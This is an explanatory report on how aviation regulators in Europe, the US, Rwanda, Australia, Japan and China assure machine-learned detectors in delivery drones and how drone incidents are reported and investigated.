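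The company must therefore also test the network's robustness. For the aircraft detector, this could mean using images with sensor noise, fog or raindrops on the lens, and scenes from outside its operating domain. EASA also suggests "adversarial" cases, in which engineers search for images that cause errors. Formal methods, which use mathematical proof, can help, but only for small changes to particular inputs. Engineers might prove that no slight change in brightness would make the network miss the aircraft in one photograph, but they cannot yet prove that it will detect every Cessna.

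### On the aircraft and in service

Engineers often change a network to fit it on a drone's small computer, for example by removing some weights or storing each one with fewer digits. These changes can affect which aircraft the network detects. If a distant aircraft scores 0.51 in the laboratory and 0.49 on the drone, and the threshold is 0.50, the drone misses it. EASA therefore wants the company to assess the effect of each change and rerun the test set on the version that will fly.

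Once the component is in service, the company must define performance indicators, look for deviations and keep records that investigators can use. EASA is particularly concerned about drift, in which conditions gradually move away from those in the training data. For example, a company might train its detector in Texas and later expand to Michigan, where snow changes the background.

The company could find aircraft that the detector missed by comparing the camera's detections with ADS-B broadcasts after each flight. If 200 broadcasting aircraft came within the camera's range in a month and it detected 184, it missed 8 per cent. This test would cost almost nothing because it uses ordinary flights. It would be a weaker check on the detection of gliders and balloons, which look different and are less likely to broadcast, but it could reveal a general decline in detection before an accident did.

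EASA's process explains what a company should examine more thoroughly than how to examine it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, points out that EASA provides no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting its objectives. It also finds little guidance on translating the drone's operating domain into requirements for the network. Two companies could therefore follow the same process and apply very different standards. EASA also does not set a maximum miss rate, so the limit for a drone's detector would have to come from SORA or another standard.

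### The FAA's roadmap and later work

The FAA has published less detail than EASA. In its 2024 roadmap, it gives priority to frozen models and encourages companies to begin with applications where failure would do less harm. The FAA describes small drones as "ideal vehicles" for gaining early experience.

Under the roadmap, the FAA works project by project. It agrees on tailored criteria with each company in an "issue paper", then turns what several projects have in common into policy. The FAA planned to draft a policy statement and a memo on machine learning by the end of 2024 and to publish its first position papers in early 2026. It set no date for advisory circulars, its usual form of general guidance.

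A June 2026 FAA research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI, and more research on real-time monitoring. The roadmap is more conservative. It predicts that the existing regulations on aircraft systems will be adequate for frozen models, although developers will need new methods to show compliance.

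The report's date is misleading because the research ran from September 2021 to September 2024. It ended only two months after the FAA published the roadmap, before there was much experience with the exemptions for Zipline and Amazon.

The plan to learn from drones depends on the FAA collecting the right data, which those exemptions don't guarantee. UPS, for example, must report near collisions but not how often its detector misses something in service. A company could fly for years without giving the FAA much new evidence about how learned detectors fail.

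### The joint industry standard

Both regulators hope to rely on an industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324. A joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, has been working on machine learning since 2019 and is developing the standard. It would describe how to develop a learned component and assure its safety, in drones as well as crewed aircraft.

The first version of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) will cover only frozen models trained on labelled examples. Developers could use it up to design assurance level C, where a failure would have a "major" effect, but not at the more critical levels A and B. It will not cover cybersecurity or human factors. The FAA has suggested level D for small drones, so a delivery drone's detector would probably fall within these limits.

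SAE's first ballot on the standard ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's WG-114 page still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked examples are due in June 2027. The examples may matter more to small companies than the standard itself, because they should show what acceptable evidence looks like.

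### What a run-time monitor can and cannot do

A run-time monitor can reduce the need for evidence about the learned component. In ASTM's standard practice F3269, the monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour with fixed limits, and a switch hands control to a simple backup when the aircraft is about to exceed one.

Suppose a learned planner steers a delivery drone at 28 metres per second (about 100 km/h) inside a fixed boundary. If the backup can slow the drone at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 98 metres to stop. The drone travels another 14 metres if the monitor and switch take half a second to react, and the engineers allow 8 metres for position error. The monitor must therefore act when the drone is 120 metres from the boundary and flying straight towards it.

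Like the containment monitors used under SORA, this monitor is simple enough for engineers to check by conventional methods. If the planner heads out of the area once in 100 flight hours, and the monitor fails to stop it once in 10,000 attempts, the drone will leave the area about once in a million hours, so the company does not need to prove that the planner is anywhere near that reliable.

The calculation assumes that a fault in one system does not affect the other. If both use the same satellite receiver and it is wrong by 200 metres, the monitor will wrongly register the drone as safely inside the boundary. The MK30's crashes in Oregon show the danger, because one false altitude reading made the software stop the motors. A monitor using the same reading would probably have missed the error.

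The FAA's roadmap also raises the question of why a monitor's backup, if it can guarantee safety, is not used all the time. For a delivery drone, the reason is that the backup can stop the drone or fly it home but cannot deliver the package. Relying on the backup works because flying home is usually safe. An airliner on final approach does not always have such a simple safe option.

A more serious problem is that a monitor cannot react to an aircraft that no sensor has detected. If a white Cessna without a transmitter approaches against a white cloud and the camera misses it, the planner keeps the drone on course. The monitor does not intervene, because the drone's height, speed and position are all within limits.

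A monitor can sometimes detect conditions that are bad for the camera. It could measure brightness or haze and send the drone home when either leaves the network's operating domain. This would prevent some misses, but not isolated ones in good weather.

The drone needs another sensor to find the Cessna. If a camera misses 10 per cent of aircraft and a set of microphones misses 20 per cent, the two together miss only 2 per cent, provided their failures are independent. But a white glider is hard to see and almost silent, so both sensors may miss it. If the microphones also miss every aircraft the camera misses, the combined rate stays at 10 per cent. The company must therefore test the sensors together, and the microphones may need a learned detector of their own.

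### Judging behaviour or construction

Regulators could judge a learned component entirely by its behaviour and its effect on safety. This approach is attractive because the pilot of a nearby Cessna needs the drone to turn away, whatever software controls it, and a well-documented training process does not prove that it will. Rules about how components are built can also go out of date when engineers invent new methods, and such rules may hold a learned detector to a stricter standard than a radar that performs worse.

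The FAA has explored this approach with NASA under the name "Overarching Properties". The developer argues that the specified behaviour is what users need, that the system behaves as specified, and that anything else it does is harmless. The FAA considers the third claim the hardest to prove for AI. For example, a detector might find every aircraft in a test but also react to the shadow of a tree, sending the drone down towards a cable. The roadmap also proposes an industry standard for testing some learned systems as "black boxes", without examining how they work internally.

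EASA requires behavioural tests of a machine-learned model, but it also wants evidence about the model's data and training. It told the Asian and Pacific regulators that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" that produced it. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, goes further. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses and that humans must remain the only decision-makers. Taken literally, this would exclude most of the learned detectors now flying on delivery drones.

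The disagreement is about how well tests can represent real flights. Suppose two companies' detectors each pass a test of 3,000 encounters without a miss, but the test includes no balloons. The first company trained its network on hundreds of balloon flights, and the second used none. The first detector is probably safer near balloons, but the regulator would learn this only by asking about the training data.

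If the test had included 3,000 balloon encounters, the training data would matter much less, because the results would show directly whether each detector could find balloons. Evidence about how a detector was built is therefore most useful for situations that the tests barely cover, and the regulator can also use it to decide which tests to add.

The best approach for delivery drones is to judge the machine-learned component mainly by its behaviour in tests, and to ask how it was built only where that affects what the results show. The company should show that the test encounters were not used in training, list the conditions the training data covered, and report what changed in each update. The component should then have to pass an independent test with a published limit on misses. This would require far less paperwork than EASA's full process, but considerably more evidence than the published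 conditions of the American exemptions.

Neither test results nor records of the training data are yet enough for a component whose failure could bring down an airliner. To support a miss rate below one in a million, a company would need about 3 million independent encounters without a miss. Good records of the training data would make the claim more believable but would not replace those encounters. EASA will initially accept components trained on labelled examples only below levels A and B. It limits developers to level D for networks that learn from unlabelled data.

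### From drones to passenger aircraft

EASA and the FAA both expect to raise these limits as they gain experience. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the NPA leaves room for what EASA calls "controlled experimentation". The FAA wants to move gradually from less critical systems to more critical ones. Some lessons from drones should carry over to more critical systems, as engineers discover common labelling mistakes and regulators learn which questions to ask. Recordings of light aircraft could also help companies that want to put similar cameras in conventional aircraft.

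A drone's safety record is much harder to transfer to airliners. At the scale Amazon hopes to reach by 2030, its drones would fly about 125 million hours a year. Even a year of that flying without a failure, on unchanged software, would support a failure rate of only about one per 42 million hours. The target for an airliner's most critical functions is 24 times stricter.

The operating domain would also be different. If a network detects a light aircraft head-on at 1,000 metres, a drone flying at 58 knots has about 12 seconds before they meet. An airliner at 250 knots has less than six, and it cannot turn as sharply. The airliner would need a camera that sees farther and a new model, with new weights, trained on that camera's images.

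Machine learning has already contributed to one safety system for airliners. The FAA says that developers used it to create the risk models in ACAS X, the latest standard for collision avoidance equipment. ACAS X works mainly from transponder signals and looks up its advice in fixed tables that engineers can test in simulation. It is a useful precedent for learned decision rules, but a weak one for learned perception because it does not have to recognise aircraft in photographs.

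Drones could be most useful as a test of learning assurance. Before each software release, a company would predict its detector's miss rate, and after several months it would compare the prediction with the rate in service, using ADS-B broadcasts as a check. Suppose it predicted 4 per cent for each of 20 releases and measured between 3 and 5 per cent for 19 of them, but 9 per cent for the other, which it introduced in a snowy region. That would be good evidence that the method works in familiar conditions and can fail when the background changes. A regulator could use this result when considering a similar detector for a passenger aircraft, even though the network, camera and speed were different. The FAA could start collecting the predicted and measured rates now by requiring them as a condition of its exemptions.

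## Approvals in Rwanda, Australia, Japan and China

Zipline and Wing did much of their early flying outside the United States and Europe. Zipline began in Rwanda in 2016, and Wing once made more deliveries in Australia than in any other country. Companies applying for approval in a new country now want regulators to count this kind of experience. Its value depends on what regulators in the first country checked and the conditions in which the drones flew.

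### Rwanda: the operator proposes the method

The Rwanda Civil Aviation Authority approves drone flights. When Zipline started, it also ran the country's airports and air navigation services. Controlling both the airspace and the approvals probably made it easier for the authority to keep drones away from other aircraft. Embry-Riddle's *Rwanda* describes how laws of 2017 and 2019 separated these jobs.

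Rwanda's drone rules are performance-based, like the FAA's proposed Part 108, according to the World Economic Forum's *Revamping drone regulations for innovation and safety*. Autonomy Global's *How To Navigate BVLOS Regulations in Africa* reports that operators must, for example, show how their technology detects and avoids other aircraft, bad weather and obstacles. A company could propose radar, microphones or cameras, and the aviation authority would decide whether that was good enough. Mutabaruka, presenting the rules for the authority, said they cover every type of drone and both Rwandan and foreign operators. The authority intends to use this approach until the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation body, sets standards.

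The approach suits new technology, because a rule that required a particular sensor could have excluded Zipline's microphones. But it leaves a lot to the regulator's judgment. If a rule requires a system to detect other aircraft, the regulator must still decide how many it may miss, and a small authority may have few specialists who can make that decision for a neural network.

Rwanda requires a drone to stay within radio line of sight, where nothing blocks the direct signal from the ground, unless its operator gets special approval. From 400 feet (122 metres) the radio horizon over flat land is roughly 28 miles (45 km) away, and hills bring it closer. Zipline's long-range drone serves customers up to 72 miles from its base, so its longest routes would need that approval. The EastAfrican's *Rwanda skies now open for commercial drone flyers* reports that a revision of the rules let commercial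 operators apply to fly at night and dropped a $1 million insurance requirement that operators had been getting round.

The World Economic Forum helped design Rwanda's drone rules, so its praise for them is not independent. But *What the world can learn from Rwanda's approach to drones* makes the good point that by the time Amazon got clearance for one drone in the United States, the company was already several versions ahead. A performance requirement stays the same when the drone changes, although the company still needs evidence that the new version meets it.

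*Five years later Rwandan government Zipline International have created instant logistics*, an opinion article in The New Times, traces the evidence behind Zipline's approval to a series of test phases in which the partners shared data to support each next step. The first flights carried blood and other medical supplies to rural hospitals. WeeTracker's *Rwanda Expands Drone Delivery Nationwide, Now Includes Groceries* reports that Zipline is now expanding across the country and into cities, with help from a $150 million US State Department award made in late 2025. Most of the Rwandan record therefore comes from deliveries to known medical sites, and home delivery in cities is much newer.

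### Australia: one company certificate and many areas

Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) divided its approval of Wing into three parts:

1. An operator certificate covered the company and its procedures.
2. An area approval covered each place where Wing wanted to fly.
3. An exemption released Wing from two rules that protect people on the ground. The first keeps drones 30 metres from bystanders. The second says that a drone over a populous area must fly high enough to get clear of it if any component fails, which a small drone at delivery height can't do.

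Wing also needed noise approval from the federal infrastructure department. According to *Drone deliveries*, a government guide, operators may also need planning permission.

CASA officials told a committee of Canberra's local parliament that CASA relied mainly on the SORA method to inform its decisions, and that the trial had given them no safety concerns (ACT Legislative Assembly, *Inquiry into drone delivery systems in the ACT*, 2019). Twice in 2018 a pilot had landed a drone early as a precaution, without injury or damage.

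The trial lasted 18 months and included 3,000 deliveries, according to Australian Aviation's *Wing drone delivery service takes flight* (2019). This alone was weak evidence of safety. After 3,000 flights without an injury, the true injury rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 flights, and Wing later made about 1,000 deliveries a day. CASA must have relied more on Wing's safety case, the company's written argument that its operation was safe. CASA's *Drone delivery services* says the safety case included information about the drones' reliability.

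| Date | Place | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Bonython, a Canberra suburb, and nearby areas | Trial deliveries |
| April 2019 | North Canberra | First regular service |
| 2019 | Logan, a city of 300,000 near Brisbane | More than 1,000 deliveries a day by 2022 |
| By October 2024 | Eastern suburbs of Melbourne | About 250,000 residents within reach |
| January 2026 | All remaining areas | Wing ends its Australian service |

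Warwick reported in *Wing Looks To Expand Drone Deliveries As Others Falter* that more than half of Wing's first 100,000 deliveries took place in Logan within eight months. Wing's *Response to the Government's Aviation Green Paper* put the Australian total above 350,000 and said that most were in densely populated areas.

CASA made it easier for Wing to expand as the regulator gained experience. It first gave Wing separate exemptions for Canberra and Logan, then replaced them in March 2024 with a single exemption, *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operation Near People and Over Populous Areas (Wing Aviation)* (2024), which applied in every area that CASA approved. Wing had to tell CASA where its drones would take off and land, keep monthly safety records and deliver only to registered customers at locations approved in advance. The four-page exemption has no conditions on flight software, detection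 or updates, although CASA could add conditions for each area. UPS's American exemption, by comparison, had 95 conditions.

### How closely CASA looked at Wing's drone

SORA's levels suggest how far CASA examined Wing's aircraft. In the speech *RPAS In Australian Skies 2026*, CASA's head, Spence (2026), announced the authority's first approval at SAIL III, for another company's aircraft. Wing had already left, so CASA had presumably rated its service at SAIL II or lower. CASA's *AusSORA* (2026), the Australian version of the method, says that the authority does not assess a drone's technical systems at SAIL I and II, where safety depends mainly on the organisation, its procedures and the pilot's competence. CASA published this guide after Wing's service ended, but SORA's requirements had always increased with the level.

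One exception may well have applied to Wing. Under the 2026 tables, a drone as fast as Wing's starts in ground risk class 6 over a suburb. To reach SAIL II, it must come down to class 3, and the operator must also show that there is little air traffic. Declaring that most people are indoors lowers the class by one. An operator could get the other two reductions by showing that the drone does little harm when it hits someone, and CASA does assess the technical side of that claim. *Wing Drone Delivery* (Raju, 2026) gives the drone's weight as 5.3 kg and describes an airframe designed to break up on impact, so Wing had a good case. But such an assessment would cover how hard the drone hits a person, not whether its learned vision models can tell a road from a tree.

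Wing's way of operating made those models less important. The drone avoided crewed aircraft by receiving their ADS-B broadcasts. It hovered while lowering packages on a tether at locations approved in advance, so it stayed above a garden shed even if a vision model mislabelled the shed. The main weakness was aircraft that do not broadcast ADS-B, and Wing urged the Australian government to get more crewed aircraft to carry the equipment.

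Outsiders cannot check how CASA weighed any of this. In November 2022, J Doe asked CASA for Wing's safety cases and incident reports under freedom of information law (*Wing Aviation*). CASA (2023) replied the following January, and the website hosting the request marks it as refused.

A Wing spokesperson told Nelson (2026), for *Wing quietly axes Australian drone delivery operations*, that the company was leaving to focus on growing demand in the United States. Wing had earlier complained about Australian costs, including hundreds of thousands of dollars in assessment fees. CASA has since simplified area approvals for other operators. In a trial that began in October 2025, companies that meet its criteria can assess their own areas for BVLOS flights. Eight organisations were using 19 such areas by the time of Spence's speech.

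### Japan: a certified design before flights over people

Japan put much more weight on the drone. Its revised Civil Aeronautics Act took effect on 5 December 2022 and allowed "Level 4" flights, in which a drone flies beyond visual line of sight over populated areas with no observers below. Level 3 covers similar flights over places where nobody is expected to be. A Level 4 operator needs three things:

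- a first-class type certificate for the design, followed by a check of the individual aircraft;
- a pilot with a first-class licence; and
- permission from the transport ministry for the operation, based on a risk assessment.

The Japanese company ACSL received the first such type certificate in March 2023, for its PF2-CAT3 drone. Later that month, Japan Post used it for the country's first Level 4 delivery, in Okutama, a mountain town in western Tokyo. The airline group ANA flew the same model on the remote island of Kumejima that November. These early flights were demonstrations in sparsely populated places, although Level 4 was meant to allow flights over populated areas.

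In Australia, Wing flew thousands of trial deliveries and then expanded suburb by suburb, whereas in Japan, ACSL had to prove its design before it could make any deliveries of this kind. Japan's approach better protects the first people under the route, but it makes it harder to gather evidence from real deliveries, and a company that often changes its drone has to keep returning to the regulator.

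In December 2023 Japan's transport ministry added a less demanding option, Level 3.5. A licensed and insured operator may cross roads and thinly populated land without posting observers if the pilot uses the drone's camera to confirm that nobody is underneath. The operator does not need a first-class type certificate. Level 3.5 suits village deliveries, and it gives companies less reason to certify a drone for Level 4.

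Japan's certification criteria, including a section on software, are close to the FAA's durability and reliability tests. Such tests do not single out neural networks. The check at Level 3.5 depends on a person watching video. A learned detector could help by marking people on the screen, but a pilot who came to trust it might stop looking carefully. The ministry would then need to know how many people the detector misses, even though the rule treats the pilot as the safeguard.

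### China: operator certificates and fixed routes

China's national drone regulations took effect on 1 January 2024. The Civil Aviation Administration of China certifies operators of all but the smallest drones, with some exceptions such as farming. It requires airworthiness certification only for designs above 25 kg, while lighter drones must meet product safety standards. Amazon's 38 kg MK30 would need certification, but a drone that carries takeaway meals is well below the limit. Operators also need clearance to fly in controlled airspace, which includes everything above 120 metres.

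Meituan, China's largest food delivery company, started drone deliveries in Shenzhen in 2021. Its drones carry meals from shopping centres to pickup kiosks near homes and offices. By the end of 2024 the company had opened 53 routes in several cities and completed more than 450,000 orders.

Fixed routes let Meituan fly in very dense cities while relying less on the drones' perception. Staff can survey each route for buildings and cables before the first flight. The drone lands on a purpose-built kiosk, so it does not have to find clear ground in an unfamiliar garden, and it does not matter if its network was never trained on trampolines or washing lines. The service is less convenient because customers have to walk to the kiosk. Obstacles can also appear after a survey, such as the newly raised crane that Amazon's drones hit in Arizona.

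Meituan's record is strong evidence about flights along these routes, but weaker evidence about new ones. The 8,000th flight past the same building adds almost nothing to what the first few hundred showed about fixed obstacles, so the useful sample for that risk is closer to 53 routes than to 450,000 flights. Even if none of the 53 had a dangerous cable that the survey missed, up to 5.5 per cent of all possible routes could have one, at 95 per cent confidence.

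### Whether a good record carries across borders

At an ICAO regional event in May 2026, Zipline asked regulators to recognise test data from other countries and to avoid "resetting approvals for every deployment". The request has some merit. A motor's record over a million hours in Africa is still good evidence of its reliability in Texas, and repeating every test would waste money that a company could spend on more important tests.

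Regulators have so far accepted this only in part. Amazon already delivers in the United States, but Information Age's *Amazon's delivery drones heading Down Under* (2026) reported that the company was recruiting someone to obtain new Australian approvals for the drone, its airspace and its operation. Regulators have also set different limits for Wing. According to Raju, a Wing pilot could oversee 50 drones in Australia. In the United States the limit is 32 under Part 135 and 100 under Part 107. Wing's safety record cannot explain the threefold difference between the two US limits, since both come from the same agency.

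Regulators that share a method can still apply it differently. CASA uses SORA, but it calls worldwide harmonisation "challenging" because the risk to people on the ground varies so much between countries. It added a population band for areas more sparsely populated than any in the international version, and rejected that version's special tables for multirotor drones.

Zipline offers the best test, because its record is so large. The company reports more than 2.3 million deliveries and 130 million miles without an injury or death. At an average of 60 mph, that is about 2.2 million flight hours. The 95 per cent upper bound on the death rate is then 1.4 per million hours, close to SORA's target of one. For a regulator in another country, the value of this record depends on which danger it is considering:

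| Condition | How well Zipline's African record carries to an American suburb |
|---|---|
| People on the ground | Fairly well |
| Air traffic | Poorly |
| Weather | Well for heat and heavy rain, not at all for snow and ice |
| Obstacles | Poorly, because most drops were at known sites |
| Aircraft and software | Poorly, because the suburban drone is a different design |

Rwanda is one of the most densely populated countries in Africa, with about 500 people per square kilometre, though people often describe Zipline's African flights as crossing empty countryside. If half of them are outdoors during the day, 250 people per square kilometre are exposed to a falling drone. In a suburb of 3,000 people per square kilometre with a tenth of them outdoors, the figure is 300. Planners would need better data on where people spend the day, but they could learn a lot from a safe record over Rwandan farms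 about the risk that a drone of similar reliability and weight poses to people in an American suburb.

Zipline's excellent safety record in Rwanda does not show that its drones can reliably avoid other aircraft. Suppose that a drone in quiet airspace gets onto a collision course with another aircraft once in a million hours. Zipline's 2.2 million hours would then include about two such encounters. Even if the drones avoided both, the avoidance system could still fail in up to 78 per cent of cases. Over a suburb with 20 times as many encounters, that failure rate would mean one collision in about 64,000 hours. The FAA was therefore right to consider separate tests with real aircraft before it let Zipline fly without observers.

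The change of aircraft further weakens the record as evidence. Zipline's long-range drone drops packages by parachute, while its short-range drone hovers and lowers a pod into a garden. The presentation shows 350,000 commercial flights on what appears to be the short-range drone's timeline. Even if each flight covered 20 miles, they would account for only about 5 per cent of the company's total distance. The other 95 per cent provides good evidence about Zipline's maintenance, training and management, but very little about whether the pod will hit a cable.

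The record also has to be divided by software version. At 3,000 deliveries a day, a release that is in use for six weeks covers about 126,000 flights across both aircraft. If none of them causes an injury, the bound is one injury in 42,000 flights, compared with one in 770,000 for the whole record. A regulator can reasonably give credit for earlier releases when an update does not change the relevant software. It should give much less credit when the company has retrained a detector.

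Wing's move from Logan to Dallas was an easier case. Both places have large suburbs of detached houses, and Wing used similar drones and the same method of avoiding aircraft. The main difference was the air traffic, since most aircraft around Dallas must carry ADS-B equipment. Suppose that a drone in Logan meets one aircraft in 1,000 hours and 30 per cent do not broadcast, while a drone in Dallas meets five in 1,000 hours and 2 per cent do not. The Logan drone would meet three times as many silent aircraft per hour, even though its skies are quieter. Evidence from harder conditions is more useful for judging easier ones than the reverse, so a good record in Dallas would be much less reassuring about Logan than a good record in Logan would be about Dallas. A regulator has to work out which place is harder for each danger separately.

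A company that wants a regulator to count its foreign flights should therefore break its record down by aircraft model, software release, weather and type of delivery site, and report how many other aircraft its drones met. The regulator could accept the parts that match the planned local operation and ask for local tests of the rest. Such a breakdown could also help Rwanda. If Zipline uses its short-range drone for home deliveries in Rwandan cities, the most relevant evidence will come from its deliveries to gardens in Texas and Arkansas rather than from its ten years of hospital flights in Rwanda.

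## How drone accidents are reported and investigated

Before a regulator gives credit for foreign flight hours, it needs to know what went wrong during them. In most countries, operators send reports to the aviation regulator, which rarely publishes them in full, and an independent investigator examines a few accidents and publishes its findings.

### Four sets of American duties

The NTSB's rules, *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (eCFR), require an operator to notify the agency immediately of any accident and file a report within ten days. A drone crash counts as an accident only if someone dies or suffers a serious injury, such as a broken leg, or if the drone has an airworthiness certificate and suffers substantial damage.

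Delivery drones that fly under section 44807 exemptions have no airworthiness certificate, so a crash into a roof does not legally count as an accident unless someone is killed or seriously injured.

The NTSB had set out to extend its damage test to delivery drones. Until 2022 the test applied only to drones of 300 pounds (136 kg) or more. NTSB's *Amendment to the Definition of Unmanned Aircraft Accident* (2022) explains that the agency dropped the weight limit because lighter drones had begun flying over populated areas. The agency first proposed to cover any drone with an airworthiness certificate "or approval". The Small UAV Coalition asked it to confirm that a section 44807 exemption counted as an approval, to limit the test to exempt drones, and to count damage to other people's property instead of damage to the drone. The NTSB replied that it agreed, but then deleted "or approval",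 which excluded exempt drones.

The NTSB expected airworthiness certificates to become more common as drone delivery grew. They did not, so its definition of an accident misses most of the flights that prompted the change. The definition includes drones with experimental certificates because the NTSB wanted to find faults before commercial service began. If a drone with such a certificate is wrecked on an empty test range, that counts as an accident, but the same damage to the same model flying under an exemption over a suburb does not.

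An operator must also notify the NTSB immediately of certain serious incidents, whether or not the aircraft has a certificate. These incidents include a flight-control failure, an in-flight fire, more than $25,000 of damage to other property, and the loss of any part of a propeller blade, unless it broke off solely from hitting the ground. The drone that hit a cable in Huntington Woods lost a propeller in the air, so Amazon probably had to notify the NTSB. For these incidents, the operator files a full report only if the agency asks for one.

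Under section 107.9, a separate rule for small drones, a pilot flying under Part 107 has ten days to tell the FAA about a serious injury, a loss of consciousness or more than $500 of damage to someone else's property. The rule does not cover deliveries by certified air carriers.

For those flights, the exemptions impose the most demanding duties. UPS must send the FAA an initial report within 24 hours of any "intervention, incident, or accident", then investigate and submit a final report on the causes and its planned corrections, for which the FAA sets no deadline. Each month, UPS must also report how many flights it started, how many had problems, how often a drone or a person initiated an immediate landing, and what happened after each lost radio link. The FAA can therefore calculate how often UPS's flights have problems, which outsiders cannot do.

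The FAA said it was standardising these conditions across companies. If Amazon's exemption has similar conditions, the FAA should have Amazon's explanation of its crane strikes, along with the changes it promised to make. Neither document has to be made public.

Part 108 would move such duties into a general rule and require manufacturers to keep flight data for at least two years. But it would also replace airworthiness certificates with "airworthiness acceptance", which does not seem to meet the NTSB's definition. Unless the NTSB changes that definition, drones approved under Part 108 could fall outside it, as exempt drones do.

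### The crane and the cable

The NTSB investigated the collision of two Amazon MK30 drones with a crane in Tolleson but declined to investigate an MK30 that clipped a cable in Waco. Neither event met the legal definition of an accident, so that definition does not explain the difference. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025) classes the first Tolleson crash as an "incident" even though the drone was substantially damaged, and notes that Amazon was flying under an exemption.

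The injury reported at Tolleson did not meet the definition either. A police sergeant quoted by The Washington Times (2025) said that one person was treated for smoke inhalation, although the NTSB's record lists no injuries. Smoke inhalation would count as a serious injury only if it led to something like a hospital stay of more than 48 hours.

The NTSB can investigate any event that it thinks threatens air safety, and Tolleson was a better use of its time than Waco. In Tolleson, two drones hit the same obstacle within ten minutes and both batteries burned, while in Waco a drone with damaged propellers landed under control. An NTSB spokesperson told FLYING that Waco was a "non-action event", which doesn't give much of a reason for the decision. A year later, another MK30 hit a cable and ended up in power lines. With hindsight, Waco deserved at least a short investigation, because a minor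 accident can have the same cause as a serious one.

The Small UAV Coalition, commenting on the 2022 rule, disagreed with the NTSB about how to measure an accident's seriousness. The Coalition argued that counting damage to the drone would discourage companies from building drones that crumple to protect whoever they hit. The NTSB answered that the cost of damage to other property is arbitrary and may be unrelated to safety. Both are right, because a soft drone may break apart harmlessly, and the same software fault may make a drone destroy a parked car one day and hit an empty lawn the next. For learned software, a better trigger would be the drone's behaviour, such as hitting something it should have avoided.

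### Rules in other countries

European operators report to their national aviation authority under Regulation 376/2014. A person who must report an event has 72 hours to do so, and the company has 72 hours from when it learns of the event. If the company finds a safety risk, it must send its preliminary analysis within 30 days and should normally finish the analysis within three months. For drones that need no certificate or declaration, the duty to report covers only events that involve a crewed aircraft or cause a death or serious injury. A cable strike like the one in Waco might therefore not have to be reported.

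Britain kept the European system after leaving the EU. Its investigators are willing to investigate drone accidents that hurt nobody, including Amazon's crash in Darlington. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) describes an earlier case in which a large Australian-built drone did not respond to its pilot's "kill switch" and climbed to about 8,000 feet (2,400 metres), into airspace where flights wait to land at Gatwick. It fell into a field about 40 metres from occupied houses. The ATSB took part in the investigation because international rules give the country of manufacture a role. American investigators could join the Darlington inquiry on the same basis, which could help if the evidence is on Amazon's computers in the United States.

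| Regime | Main events to report | Recipient | Deadline | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, NTSB rules | Accidents and listed serious incidents | NTSB | Immediately | Reports on cases it investigates |
| US, small-drone rule | Serious injury, or over $500 of damage to others' property | FAA | 10 days | No duty to publish |
| US, UPS exemption | Near collisions, failures to stay well clear, other incidents | FAA | Immediately or 24 hours | No duty to publish |
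| EU | Significant safety risks, with the limits above for some drones | National authority | 72 hours | Summary statistics and investigators' reports |
| Britain | Much the same as the EU | CAA, and investigators for accidents | 72 hours, or immediately for accidents | Investigators' and near-miss reports |
| Australia | Deaths, serious injuries and other events that depend on the type of drone | ATSB | Immediately or 72 hours | Investigators' reports |
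| Japan | Serious injury, property damage, loss of control, fire, and collisions or near collisions with aircraft | Transport ministry | Without delay | Ministry's list of events and investigators' reports |
| China | Abnormal flights that cause a safety problem | Air traffic management | 24 hours after landing | No clear duty to publish |

Japan has the broadest list of reportable events specific to drones. Its revised Civil Aeronautics Act covers loss of control even when nothing is damaged, so it would have covered the shutdowns of two MK30s over Oregon. China's wording leaves more to the operator, who has to decide whether an abnormal flight caused a safety problem.

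### A Wing drone on a power line

On 29 September 2022 a Wing drone carrying a food order came down on a power line in Browns Plains, near Brisbane. *Wing delivery drone crashes into power lines in Australia* (Wessling, 2022) reports that about 2,000 homes lost power for 45 minutes and 300 for three hours. According to the electricity company, Energex, the drone was exposed to 11,000 volts, caught fire and fell to the ground.

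Wing told the press that its drone had made a "precautionary controlled landing" and come to rest on the power line, and that the power cut followed two hours later. DroneDJ's *Wing delivery drone lands on electrical lines, cutting power in Aussie town* (2022) relayed a report that workers found the food still hot, whereas DroneXL (2022) described little more than the drone's burnt-out remains.

Neither company explained in its statement why the drone had to land or why it landed where it did. DroneXL asked why it was above a power line, since Wing's software is supposed to plan routes around such hazards. The line may have been missing from the map, or the drone may have had no better landing place within reach. Wing also uses learned vision models to label the ground, and one of them may have failed to recognise the wires. Each explanation would require a different correction. A later request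 to CASA for Wing's incident reports failed.

Australian investigators have published detailed findings on other drones. When a light show over Melbourne's Docklands lost 427 of its 500 drones in July 2023, the ATSB's *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* found that the wind had exceeded the drones' published limits. Errors had appeared on the control computer before the drones began to collide. Other operators can apply these findings by adding a wind alarm that is hard to ignore.

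*Collision with terrain*, a short ATSB report on a helicopter accident, explains that the agency sets the scope of an investigation by weighing the likely safety benefit against the resources needed. By that test, a delivery company's first emergency landing on a power line is a good candidate for an in-depth investigation, since thousands of later flights may rely on the same landing software.

### A miss that harms nobody

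A delivery drone's camera might fail to detect a light aircraft, and the two might pass 1,000 feet (305 metres) apart at the same height without either changing course.

The NTSB's rules and the small-drone rule don't require a report of this encounter, because it caused no injury or damage. UPS's exemption requires one within 24 hours, because the aircraft came within 2,000 feet, the company's well-clear distance. The exemption's rule is the clearest because it depends on a measurable distance.

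The other regimes rely more on judgment. The EU and Britain would require a report if the encounter posed a significant risk, and Japan would require one if there was a danger of collision. In Australia, whether the drone operator must report depends on the type of drone, but the other pilot would normally have to report a near collision. A thousand feet might or might not qualify under any of these rules. China's regulations would probably not apply unless someone decided that the flight had been abnormal.

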